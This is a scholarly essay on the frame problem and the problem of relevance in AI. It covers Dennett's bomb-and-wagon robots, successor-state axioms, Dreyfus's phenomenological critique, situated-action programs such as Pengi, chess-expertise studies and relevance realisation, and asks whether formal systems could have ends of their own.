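# Whether formal systems can determine what is relevant and choose their own ends

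## What the dispute is about: relevance, formal systems and ends

People and other animals seem to notice what matters in a situation without first checking everything that does not, and to act for ends of their own. Philosophers of mind, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether formal rules can capture these two abilities. Some writers hold that they can capture neither, and some of them conclude that no computer program could have goals of its own. Their opponents reply that a program can learn or compute what is relevant, and that having goals requires neither life nor a mind free of rules. Within artificial intelligence (AI), the argument over relevance grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty in logic.

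The best-known illustration of that problem is Dennett's (1984) story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels*. The first robot, R1, has only to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it.

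The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it plans to do. It has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next model, R2D1, has a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing until the bomb goes off. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it must first put on a list of things to ignore.

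R2D1's failure is the instructive one because its tags may all be correct. It still has to derive and examine each implication before tagging it as irrelevant, which is the work the tags were meant to save. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who explains that logic makes this hard to avoid because each axiom added to a classical logical system permits more conclusions and removes none. Axioms about relevance would keep all the unwanted theorems and add new ones about their irrelevance. Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects what to consider without going through everything.

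All three robots store their knowledge as sentences and derive further sentences from it, so their failures count against that design. Dennett did not claim that they count against every possible program. He thought that everyone who believes a physical mechanism does people's thinking faces the same difficulty. A person making a midnight snack uses a few facts out of a vast store, and something in that person must be selecting them. He also pointed out that intelligent people overlook obvious things all the time. A machine would therefore have to select relevant facts quickly and fairly reliably, but it could make some mistakes.

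### The logical frame problem and its solution

The original problem was much narrower. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a plan would reach its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary, such as that the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home. It did not follow that the two would get into conversation, because the premises did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. They had to add a statement that it does not, and they saw that every combination of an action and a changeable fact might need such a statement, now called a frame axiom.

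The number of statements needed grows quickly. Suppose a modest domain has 50 possible actions and 100 facts that can change, and each action changes 2 of those facts. Describing what the actions change takes 50 × 2 = 100 statements, while describing what they leave unchanged takes 50 × 98 = 4,900. In their teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate the number of statements needed at roughly twice the number of actions times the number of facts, or about 10,000 here. Their list of things that do not affect an object's colour includes opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada. A general axiom that blue things stay blue would be shorter, but it would be false if the robot could paint.

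One way out is to let a program assume that a fact persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has exceptions that nobody can list in full, and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes the best-known difficulty with these logics, the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. One of the new logics gave equal support to two outcomes, one in which Fred dies and one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait.

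The other way out stays within ordinary logic. Instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged, one lists, for each fact, the actions that could change it. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* traces the move to Andrew Haas in 1987 and gives an example: if a robot was holding an object and now is not, the action in between was putting that object down. Raymond Reiter turned the idea into a general recipe in 1991. Its product is the successor-state axiom, one for each changeable fact, and teaching slides from York University build one for a block on a table. Written out in full, with *do(a, s)* standing for the situation that results from action *a* in situation *s*, it comes to this:

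OnTable(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = moveToTable(x) ∨ (OnTable(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y a = move(x, y))

Under this axiom, block *x* is on the table after an action if and only if the action moved *x* to the table, or *x* was already on the table and the action did not move it onto something else. The "only if" makes the frame axioms unnecessary. Because the axiom covers everything that can put the block on the table or take it off, we can deduce that opening a door leaves the block where it was. The domain of 50 actions and 100 facts now needs 100 axioms. These include the 100 statements of effects as clauses, and the 4,900 statements of non-effects are no longer needed.

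Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his title. According to the York slides, the problem is solved for actions with a definite outcome, which excludes flipping a coin. Thielscher (1998) objected that successor-state axioms solve only the representational side of the problem, because although they shorten the description, a program that computes the next situation may still have to go through all 100 axioms to find that 98 facts haven't changed. Later work extended the solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Gryz doubts this because the thinking machines that the problem had prevented anyone from building still don't exist. His objection is weak against the logical result, since a compact way of writing down non-effects was never going to produce a thinking machine by itself, but it shows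 how much more people had come to expect from a solution.

### What the solution leaves over

Suppose R1 had successor-state axioms. The axiom for the bomb's location would include a clause under which the bomb moves when something pulls the wagon and the bomb is on it. R1 could derive the fatal consequence of its plan from that clause. But a designer would have to write the clause, and would first have to notice that wagons carry whatever is on them. The designer would also have to decide that the bomb's location belongs among the 100 facts and the pattern of the wallpaper does not. The axioms would therefore record judgements about relevance that a person had already made.

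A system can also have the right knowledge and still fail to find the piece it needs. Dennett asks his readers to imagine that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon. The wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, no live elephants will be in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last matters, but its probability doesn't distinguish it from the others. Dennett used the case to argue that the frame problem is distinct from the problem of induction, the question of what past experience entitles anyone to expect, because his robot has perfect expectations and still cannot use them in time. The philosopher James Fetzer, by contrast, treated the frame problem as a special case of induction.

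A robot's task helps determine what is relevant, but the robot must still work out what matters to that task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if its job is to clean the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters. Circumstances can also change what is relevant while the task stays the same. Gryz adds to Dennett's story that the air outside the room might be cold enough to freeze the bomb, which would make pulling the wagon out quite safe. The temperature would then be relevant, though no robot had any reason to consider it. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, saw a regress in relying on context to determine relevance, since recognising a context already requires picking out its relevant features. Jerry Fodor,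 who believed that much of the mind is a computer, worried that anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else.

This larger difficulty is the problem of relevance: how an agent picks out what bears on its situation from indefinitely many features. Hayes called it "the whole pudding". Much of the literature also calls it the frame problem, so writers using that term have often been arguing about different problems. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, asked people to keep "frame problem" for the narrow puzzle, which he considered essentially solved, and to find another name for the general one. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complained that philosophers had applied the term to objections only superficially connected to the original. McCarthy's request did not succeed, and the term is still used broadly. For example, Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large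 Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested current language models on the frame problem by having them decide which facts about a city matter for getting to the library, a task that involved no logical axioms.

### Three meanings of "formal system"

People who say that no formal system can solve the problem of relevance may be denying any of three different things.

A formal system, in the strict sense, is a set of symbols and rules that fix which steps are permitted, regardless of what the symbols mean. R1D1 is such a system. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed in 1976 that manipulating symbols in this way is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and much of the early criticism targeted them and their allies. That criticism is directed at explicit rules, meaning sentences about the world and further rules about which sentences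 to consult.

In a much wider sense, "formal system" covers every algorithm, meaning every finite procedure that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. A neural network on an ordinary computer counts, although nobody wrote a rule about relevance into it. So would a program produced by simulated evolution. McCarthy and Hayes considered that route in 1969 and thought it might work, but called it dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence might get out of control. McCarthy later remarked that a universal Turing machine can be extremely simple, in which case nearly everything depends on its program, which is hard to see as a set of assertions about anything. Dennett wrote that "explicit rule-following is not the problem". He thought the open question was how to design something that reliably ignores what it should,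 by whatever means.

The remaining sense concerns the system's model of the world. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage, writing about rational decision, called a situation a small world if one can list all its possible states and all the available actions in advance. A large world is one where this is impossible. Telephoning a friend, for example, can be treated as a small world with perhaps three outcomes: the friend answers, the line is busy, or nobody picks up. One can give each a probability and plan accordingly. But McCarthy and Hayes listed seven other things that might go wrong for someone who first has to look up the number, including a page missing from the directory, an entry inked out, a misprint by the telephone company, and the friend suddenly falling ill. They remarked that one can think of as many more as one wishes. Adding an outcome called "anything else" completes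 the list on paper, but the caller still would not know what to do if it occurred.

Early AI did its best work in small worlds, such as chess or a table of toy blocks, where the designer could fix the relevant facts beforehand. People also limit what is relevant when they agree to treat something as a puzzle. Dennett repeats McCarthy's joke about a solver who ignores this agreement. Asked how three missionaries and three cannibals can cross a river in a boat for two, the solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge. When told that the riddle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out.

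An argument against formal systems in one of these senses may not apply to the others. Suppose someone shows that no finite set of general principles captures what an experienced nurse notices on a ward. Her skill is then uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could state it as rules. It could still be computable, because a trained network might have the skill without containing any such principles. Only the reverse inference is sound. If no algorithm could do something, then no system of explicit rules could do it either, since a Turing machine can follow explicit rules.

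A problem can belong to a small world, with every possible answer listed in advance, and still have no algorithm that solves it. Whether a given program will eventually stop has only two possible answers, yes and no, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right one in every case. It is more contested whether an algorithm can work when nobody has listed the possibilities. A critic may say that a program's instructions are fixed when it starts, so it can only ever operate in a small world that its programmer made. But anyone who argues from the openness of the world to the limits of computation has to explain why fixed instructions amount to a fixed set of possible situations. The alphabet is also fixed, and its 26 letters don't determine in advance everything that people will write about.

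### Means, subgoals and final ends

The word "goal" needs similar care. R1's only task is to fend for itself. It needs the battery to keep running, and it pulls the wagon to get the battery. Pulling the wagon is a means, an action performed to bring something else about. Having the battery is a subgoal, a state that R1 aims at because it serves a further goal. Keeping itself running is R1's final end, a goal pursued for its own sake. One can tell a subgoal from a final end by asking whether R1 would still have reason to pursue it if it no longer served a further goal. If R1 were permanently connected to the mains, for example, it would no longer have a reason to get the battery.

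Everyone in this dispute can accept that programs can form subgoals. The reasoning program that McCarthy and Hayes sketched in 1969 had "devised subgoals" as well as the goals that the experimenter gave it. The disagreement is about whether a program's final ends could ever be its own. R1 pursues its survival for no further purpose, but its designers chose that end. The objection cannot be only that R1 did not choose it, since no human being chose to start out wanting food and company. Some writers reserve the term "intrinsic goal" for a goal whose source is the system's own organisation, and they disagree about what counts as such a source. Others think that there are degrees of goal-setting and that artificial systems already reach some of them.

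That leaves three questions. Can a formal system, in each sense of the term, find what is relevant? Can it have ends of its own? And if it cannot find what is relevant, is that a reason to think it cannot have ends of its own?

The two abilities look independent at first, but there are signs that they are connected. Dennett mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which will repeat its routine of checking its burrow until it collapses. If any insect has ends of its own, this one does, yet it is very bad at noticing that the routine has stopped serving them. A program might be the reverse case, excellent at finding what is relevant to a task but with only the tasks that someone else assigned. However, what is relevant about the cup depends on whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard, so relevance seems to presuppose an end. And an end as general as fending for oneself gives very little guidance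 until something works out what it requires in a room with a battery, a wagon and a bomb.

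## The case that skilled action does not follow rules

For more than forty years Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not find what is relevant by applying rules. He was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when students from its AI laboratory told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work, and in 1965 it published his hostile report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He expanded the argument in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and was still revising it in the essay *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). That essay criticised robots and programs whose builders had already accepted much of his argument.

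### The regress of rules and frames

Suppose a driving instructor tells a learner to slow down in bad weather. To follow this rule, the learner has to recognise bad weather. The instructor can add that the weather is bad whenever the wipers are on, but drivers also use the wipers to clear dust, so the second rule needs a third about when it applies. If every rule needed another for its application, nobody could apply the first one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another.

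Dreyfus took this step from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein observed that a signpost alone does not determine whether to walk the way it points or the opposite way. People follow it correctly because they have learned a custom, and a written explanation of the custom would be another sign that someone could misread.

The same difficulty arises for stored knowledge. Minsky thought a few million facts about objects and their uses would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant. Minsky then suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one and supply default values for the rest. Dreyfus objected that a set of frames "isn't in a situation". The program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday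 party and not in a shop that sells balloons. It would need a second frame to recognise that, and a third to recognise when to use the second.

The linguist Gumperz gives an example of how much the situation contributes to what a question means. A secretary asks a colleague, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?", and the colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break. One could write a rule that questions about a co-worker's plans near break time are requests for cover. Gumperz thought such rules would cover too few situations and still be too vague to predict what people say. The colleague plainly recognised what the question was for, and the rule only describes that recognition afterwards.

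A programmer can answer that computers apply rules all the time without consulting further ones. A processor carries out an instruction because its circuits respond to voltages, and the regress stops there. Dreyfus could accept this, since he thought that brains also respond to physical energy without consulting anything. He objected that such a circuit responds to a fixed feature, which can matter in one situation and not in the next. He raised the same objection to the robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s, which kept consulting their sensors instead of storing an internal model of their surroundings. Dreyfus called this approach an important advance, because the robots had no stored description to update when the world changed. But they responded only to the few features that the sensors Brooks had chosen could detect.

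So the regress counts against machines in general only if we add a second premise, that whatever part of a machine works without consulting rules can respond only to features someone fixed beforehand. This was true of most of the programs Dreyfus examined in the 1960s and 1970s, but it's much less obviously true of a machine that learns what to respond to. Some later critics start a similar regress from the space of options a program searches, and they need the same kind of premise.

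### A background that is not a set of facts

Dreyfus held that the regress ends in a background of bodily skill and shared practice. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who both worked in phenomenology, a tradition that Brey (2001) describes as starting from first-person experience of the world.

Heidegger's best-known example is the hammer. A database might record that a hammer's function is hammering, but this leaves out how hammers relate to nails, why anyone builds things, and the skill of using the tool. The recorded function is one more fact, and something still has to determine when it matters. A carpenter at work does not first perceive an object and then assign a use to it. Heidegger called a thing encountered in use "ready-to-hand", and Dreyfus stressed how little the user notices the thing itself. Someone absorbed in leaving a room goes out without noticing the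 door as a door.

Merleau-Ponty argued that experience changes what a person sees. Once someone has learned her way around a city, her learning shows up in how the city looks to her, so she does not consult a stored list of streets. When a situation does not call for one clear response, or the response works badly, she learns to distinguish more finely between situations, which then call for finer responses. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the "intentional arc". He also held that the body tends towards the best available grip on what it is dealing with, as when people step back from a large painting until they can see it well, without needing to know in advance where to stand. Dreyfus compares this process to an airport radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane drifts off course, so that it guides the pilot even when it is silent. Dreyfus called this practised, unreflective responsiveness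 skilled coping.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), gives a reason to doubt that the background is a very large set of facts. She describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down a simple conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. He kept asking for more accuracy. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. Suchman thinks they had no fixed content to transcribe, since each explanation brought in new things that needed explaining. She also quotes Dreyfus on running out of his office. He does not think about whether the floor continues beyond the door. If someone asked, he would say that he had believed it did, but on her reading he would form that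 belief only in response to the question.

The exercise is good evidence that people don't have a complete list of background assumptions they could supply, but it doesn't show what they have instead. A person who understands a conversation might rely on a mechanism that generates an answer to each question as it comes up, just as anyone who can add can produce indefinitely many sums without storing them.

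### Five stages of skill

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how such a background develops in five stages, using learning to drive as their example. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sounds no instructor can describe exactly. A competent driver faces more features than anyone could attend to, so he adopts a goal, such as getting somewhere quickly, and lets it determine what he watches for. A proficient driver senses that she is entering a wet bend too fast but has to decide whether to brake, whereas an expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without making a decision.

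On this model, rules help beginners learn a skill. An expert asked for her rules can recall the ones she learned as a beginner, but she no longer uses them. The brothers thought this was why programs built from experts' stated rules tended to perform worse than the experts.

The rival explanation is that the rules have become automatic, so the expert still follows them without noticing. First-person experience cannot decide between the two, because on either account we would expect the expert to feel that no rules are involved. Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reports that conversation fits rules that speakers could not state. At each point where a speaker might stop, the speaker may select someone to talk next. If that does not happen, anyone else may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue. Suchman says that these rules only describe an orderly practice and are not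 a mechanism inside the speakers. Dreyfus made a similar point about the planets, whose orbits fit differential equations that the planets do not solve. He was right that fitting a rule is not the same as following it, but this does not prove his claim that experts act without following rules.

### Plans, canoes and penguins

Much of AI in the 1970s and early 1980s treated action as the execution of a plan. Suchman accepted that people make plans but denied that plans control their actions the way a program controls a computer. She begins her chapter on the subject by describing navigators from the Pacific islands of Truk, who reach a distant island without stating any principles or planning anything beyond the decision to go there.

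Suchman's best-known example comes from the 1987 book version of her report. A canoeist above some rapids may plan to keep left, go between two large rocks, then work hard to the right. Once she is in the current, she relies on her skill at handling a canoe. The plan is a resource because it helps to put her where she can best use that skill. Suchman compares plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also see the terrain, and someone with only the map could not work out how it corresponds to the ground. Suchman admits that this does not explain how people direct their actions according to what matters in a given context, which she calls "the outstanding problem".

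Two graduate students at MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman, tried to build something that acts in this way. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) distinguish treating a plan as a program that someone executes from treating it as a communication that someone interprets, like spoken instructions. Their best-known program, described in *Pengi*, had no plan and played a video game without an explicit model of the game's world. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Penguin and bees can both kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* illustrate the approach with two routines: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through a wall if you run into one. The program repeats this sequence because it keeps running into walls in the maze, although no instruction tells it to repeat.

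Pengi represents roles, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than labeling each bee and tracking its position. Different bees can fill this role at different moments, and Pengi treats them all alike. Agre called these deictic representations, meaning that they pick things out by their relation to the agent and its current activity. The program never has to determine whether some feature of a distant bee is relevant, because it processes a bee only when that bee fills a role in the program's current activity.

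*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) responds to a critic who argued that a system without planning would need to know what to do in every possible situation, and that even a simple task, such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", has far too many. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day that solves a version of this task with 45 blocks, which can stand in about 10⁵⁶ configurations. Its decisions come from a circuit of only 152 logic gates, connected to a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene.

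To copy a stack of blocks, Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack and then finds another block with the same letter. If there are blocks on top of the matching block, it moves a marker up to the first empty space, moves it down one block, and puts that block on the table. It repeats this until the matching block is clear. It never checks the letters on the blocks it clears away, because they don't affect the task. Blockhead therefore treats configurations that differ only in those letters as the same situation, and it acts correctly in all 10⁵⁶ configurations.

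Dennett's robot R2D1 had to derive each implication before it could ignore it. Blockhead never derives them, so a formal system can ignore most of a scene without first examining it. But Chapman decided what the task required and built Blockhead to match. He called it trivial. He thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it works in only one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot detect some kinds of novel situation. He considered these faults in the program, which skill learning might remove.

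Dreyfus gave Agre unusual credit for seeing, before he did, that for Heidegger the ready-to-hand is a use and not a special class of object. But in Pengi a rule still determines the response when a block of ice is near enough to kick. Because Agre and Chapman had decided in advance everything that could be relevant, Dreyfus concluded that Pengi, like Brooks's robots, "finesses rather than solves" the frame problem. The criticism is fair but narrower than his earlier ones. He says Pengi lacks learning, but he does not show that a program cannot learn.

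### What fast chess shows

Chess can help measure how much skilled action depends on step-by-step calculation. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players settled on promising moves much sooner than weaker experts, without considering many more moves. By his account, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

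The Dreyfus brothers described an experiment of their own in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. The addition was meant to occupy the capacity he would otherwise use to analyse the game, yet he more than held his own. This is suggestive, but it was an informal demonstration with one player. Adding spoken numbers may also leave a player free to imagine moves on a board, since that is largely visual.

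Herbert Simon, one of the first people Dreyfus criticised, and Fernand Gobet provided a larger body of evidence by studying games in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reports that Kasparov's rated skill was only slightly lower than in ordinary tournaments, although he had far less time for each move. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognising familiar patterns contributes more to such play than searching ahead.

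Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst challenged this conclusion in 2003. They took games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played rapid games, averaging under 30 seconds a move, and blindfold games at about the same speed. They compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They used a strong chess program to identify blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move the program found. The rates per 1,000 moves were 5.02 in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The classical rate was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Stricter definitions of a blunder gave the same pattern.

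These results count against Dreyfus as well as Simon. If grandmasters simply saw the right move, extra time should have helped them very little, but it prevented about a quarter of the blunders they made in rapid play. Dreyfus accepted that masters deliberate when they have time, but he thought of this mainly as checking whether they were seeing the position the right way. Looking several moves ahead is a more obvious explanation for fewer tactical blunders.

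Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, disputes how much the figures show. Players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders, which is fewer than two extra errors in a thousand moves. He thinks the play of people who relied mainly on search would have declined more. He also objects that the statistical test treats moves as independent when one blunder can lead to another, and that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at this level. Unless each theory predicts how many errors players should make, the same increase can be read as large or small.

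It is also uncertain whether fast play excludes calculation. Players who are good at ordinary chess also tend to be good at very fast chess, and many psychologists take this as evidence that skilled players rely on recognition. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) calls this evidence indirect because it depends on the assumption that players have little or no time to calculate in fast games, which the paper disputes, as its title indicates.

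Expert chess seems to depend heavily on recognition, though even grandmasters also need to calculate. The role of recognition supports Dreyfus only in part, because Gobet explains it with a computer model in which patterns of pieces stored in memory suggest moves. With 150,000 patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster knows, the model generates 85% of its moves from patterns and 15% from general rules of thumb. An expert who recognises a good move without calculating may therefore be doing something that an algorithm can also do.

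### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus relied on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman for evidence that brains can respond to relevance without representing facts. Freeman placed arrays of about sixty electrodes on the surface of a rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. He recorded the bulb's electrical activity as the rabbit sniffed odours he had trained it to respond to.

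He found that the information about each smell lay in a pattern of activity across the whole bulb, not in a small group of cells. The pattern depended less on the chemical than on what the smell had come to mean for the rabbit. When a rabbit learned a new odour, the patterns for all the odours it already knew shifted too. A rabbit that had learned the smell of sawdust and then the smell of banana produced a new pattern when it smelled sawdust again.

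Freeman explained this with the mathematics of dynamical systems. After a sniff, activity in the olfactory bulb settles into one of several stable patterns, much as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Each stable pattern is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. Learning a significant new smell adds a basin and reshapes the others. In Dreyfus's account, the bulb of a hungry rabbit near a carrot responds to the opportunity to eat without first identifying the carrot and inferring that carrots are food. If things go badly, the system moves to another attractor, and the rabbit might drag the carrot away instead.

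If this is right, an animal need not store what it has learned as separate items that it must search, which would remove one source of the frame problem. The recordings support the claim that the patterns depend on context and history, but they don't settle Freeman's further claim that the patterns are not representations. One could equally say that a pattern represents what the smell means to the rabbit. Dreyfus also concedes in a note that Freeman did not claim to know in detail how changes in the connections between neurons produce an attractor.

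Freeman ran his model on a digital computer, which is the most important fact about it for the dispute over algorithms. He thought this was possible because the olfactory bulb moves between distinct states, which numbers can represent. Dreyfus welcomed this and called the prospect "Heideggerian AI". In another note, Dreyfus proposed adding temporal-difference reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts behaviour according to whether things are going better or worse than expected. So he expected a computer to be able to run the account he thought most likely to dissolve the frame problem. It doesn't matter that the brain would be simulated, because a simulated brain that picks out the relevant smell has still picked it out.

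### Relevance within a context and across contexts

Rabbits sniffing for food are very different from people who move between unrelated activities. Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who shares much of Dreyfus's view of Heidegger, argued in a 2008 paper, *Cognition in Context*, that the frame problem is two problems. The intra-context problem is how a mechanism can act flexibly and appropriately within one context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when there is no limit to the new contexts it may have to adapt to.

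Wheeler thinks that special-purpose mechanisms can deal with the first. A female cricket finds a mate by turning towards the male's song, and her ears locate sounds of that frequency well and others poorly. She does not have to classify other noises as irrelevant, since they scarcely affect the mechanism that steers her. But an animal with many such mechanisms still needs the right one to take over at the right time. Wheeler appeals here to continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system influence one another at once, so that no part has a fixed role and the whole can reorganise itself as circumstances change. This is a proposal about where to look for an explanation, and Dreyfus complains in his review of Wheeler's 2005 book that Wheeler asks readers at this point to trust his "informed intuitions".

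Wheeler and Dreyfus disagree mainly about action-oriented representations, which are inner states that represent things only as they bear on what the agent is doing. A robot might have a state that means "something in the way on my left", with no record of what the thing is or where it is on a map. Wheeler thinks such states often help to guide skilled action. Dreyfus replies that any representation brings the frame problem back, because the system must still find the relevant representations among all those it has.

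Dreyfus's reply works against a system that stores many representations for use in many contexts, but it works poorly within a single context. If the robot's state arises only when something is in the way, the robot does not have to retrieve it from a store, just as the cricket does not retrieve the male's song. On Wheeler's division, the remaining difficulty is therefore in moving between contexts, whether or not one calls the states representations.

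Dreyfus faces the same difficulty. He says that a teacher used to a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but opens a window when the room gets too warm, and that no frame problem arises for her there. But he admits that the problem "reasserts itself when we need to change contexts". He answers that other familiar situations remain at the edge of her experience and can draw her attention. He suggests that neighbouring attractors might influence her brain in a corresponding way, and that the whole landscape of attractors collapses and forms again each time her attention shifts, as Freeman thought it did with each sniff.

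This explains at best how situations that have mattered before can matter again. Dreyfus's own example from 1972 is harder to explain. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner, may be decisive. A good judge of horses can see that such a fact matters the first time she comes across it. Dreyfus wrote that this ability "seems magical" if anything can be relevant to anything else, and then said that Merleau-Ponty and Freeman had removed the mystery. But an allergy that has never affected one of her bets is not among the familiar situations at the edge of her experience. To see its importance, she has to combine what she knows about pollen, breathing and racing, and the rabbit recordings do not explain how she does that.

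### Caring, and what neural networks would lack

At the end of the 2007 essay, Dreyfus raised what he regarded as a bigger obstacle. A carrot matters to a rabbit because the rabbit gets hungry. A model of the rabbit's brain would need something that works like hunger before any smell could be significant for it. Dreyfus thought that a program could respond to what is significant for people only if it had a model of a body very like ours, with human needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background.

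John Haugeland, a philosopher influenced by Dreyfus, had made a related point more bluntly in a 1979 essay on language: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." One of his examples is a story about a student whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up inside her jeans as she walked across campus. She had to take the jeans down in public to rescue it, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thought that to understand why this is funny, a listener has to feel some of the embarrassment as well as know about rats and jeans, and that only someone with a self-image to lose can feel it.

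Haugeland's claim could mean that a system without cares of its own cannot tell what matters to people. This claim about performance looks weak, because present language models can often explain such a joke. His claim could also mean that nothing matters *to* the system, however well it identifies what matters to us. A good explanation of the joke would not refute this second claim, which is about whether a machine has ends. But the regress of rules does not support it, since even a machine that found relevant facts without rules might not care about them.

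Dreyfus's remarks on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, also separate the two meanings. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two opposed visions of computers among researchers in the 1950s. One group wanted to use computers to manipulate symbols that stand for the world, and the other wanted to use them to model the brain. The brothers thought that the first group had won the argument too early and that its programme was now failing. The regress did not arise in the same way for networks, because a trained network can respond to a situation without containing a rule that specifies what is relevant in it.

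The brothers did not think this was enough for intelligence. Any set of examples resembles a new case in indefinitely many respects, so a network can generalise in a way that fits all its training and still strikes people as absurd. They concluded that a network would have to share the human sense of which similarities matter. To learn this from its own experience instead of from a trainer's corrections, it would require human-like needs and emotions, and a body that could move and be injured as ours can.

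This requirement is serious, but it is not a limit on algorithms. Dreyfus objected in 2007 that a sufficiently detailed computer model of human bodies and brains had no chance of being built "in the real world", which is a forecast about engineering. The requirement may also be stronger than necessary, because people leave evidence of what matters to them in almost everything they write, and a network can learn from that evidence without having a body like theirs.

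The regress therefore gives good reason to think that skilled judgement is uncodifiable in the sense introduced earlier, as John McDowell and David Wiggins have argued about practical judgement in ethics. But the regress leaves open whether skilled judgement is computable. In his last major essay on the subject, Dreyfus recommended a model that was already running on a computer, though he said it would still lack a body with needs.

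## Relevance realisation: how organisms might find what matters

Dreyfus did not explain how a judge of horses can see that an allergy matters the first time she hears of one. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke thinks this ability is the core of intelligence and has tried to describe the process behind it. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that the need to explain this process arises throughout the study of the mind. They use the term relevance realisation for the process by which an agent continually comes to treat some features of the world as mattering and ignores the rest.

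Checking every possibility is infeasible even in a small world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats a calculation from the 2012 paper, in which a chess player with about 30 options at each of 60 moves faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Players manage with heuristics, rules of thumb that greatly reduce the number of sequences they need to examine. But a heuristic for chess is useless for most other problems, and many problems have no given list of moves. Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013), in *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, use the chapter they were writing as an example. They began with a blank page and wanted a good chapter, but good chapters share no fixed set of properties, and rules such as "do not plagiarise" hardly help anyone to begin. A writer has to turn this vague problem into a more definite one before any heuristic applies.

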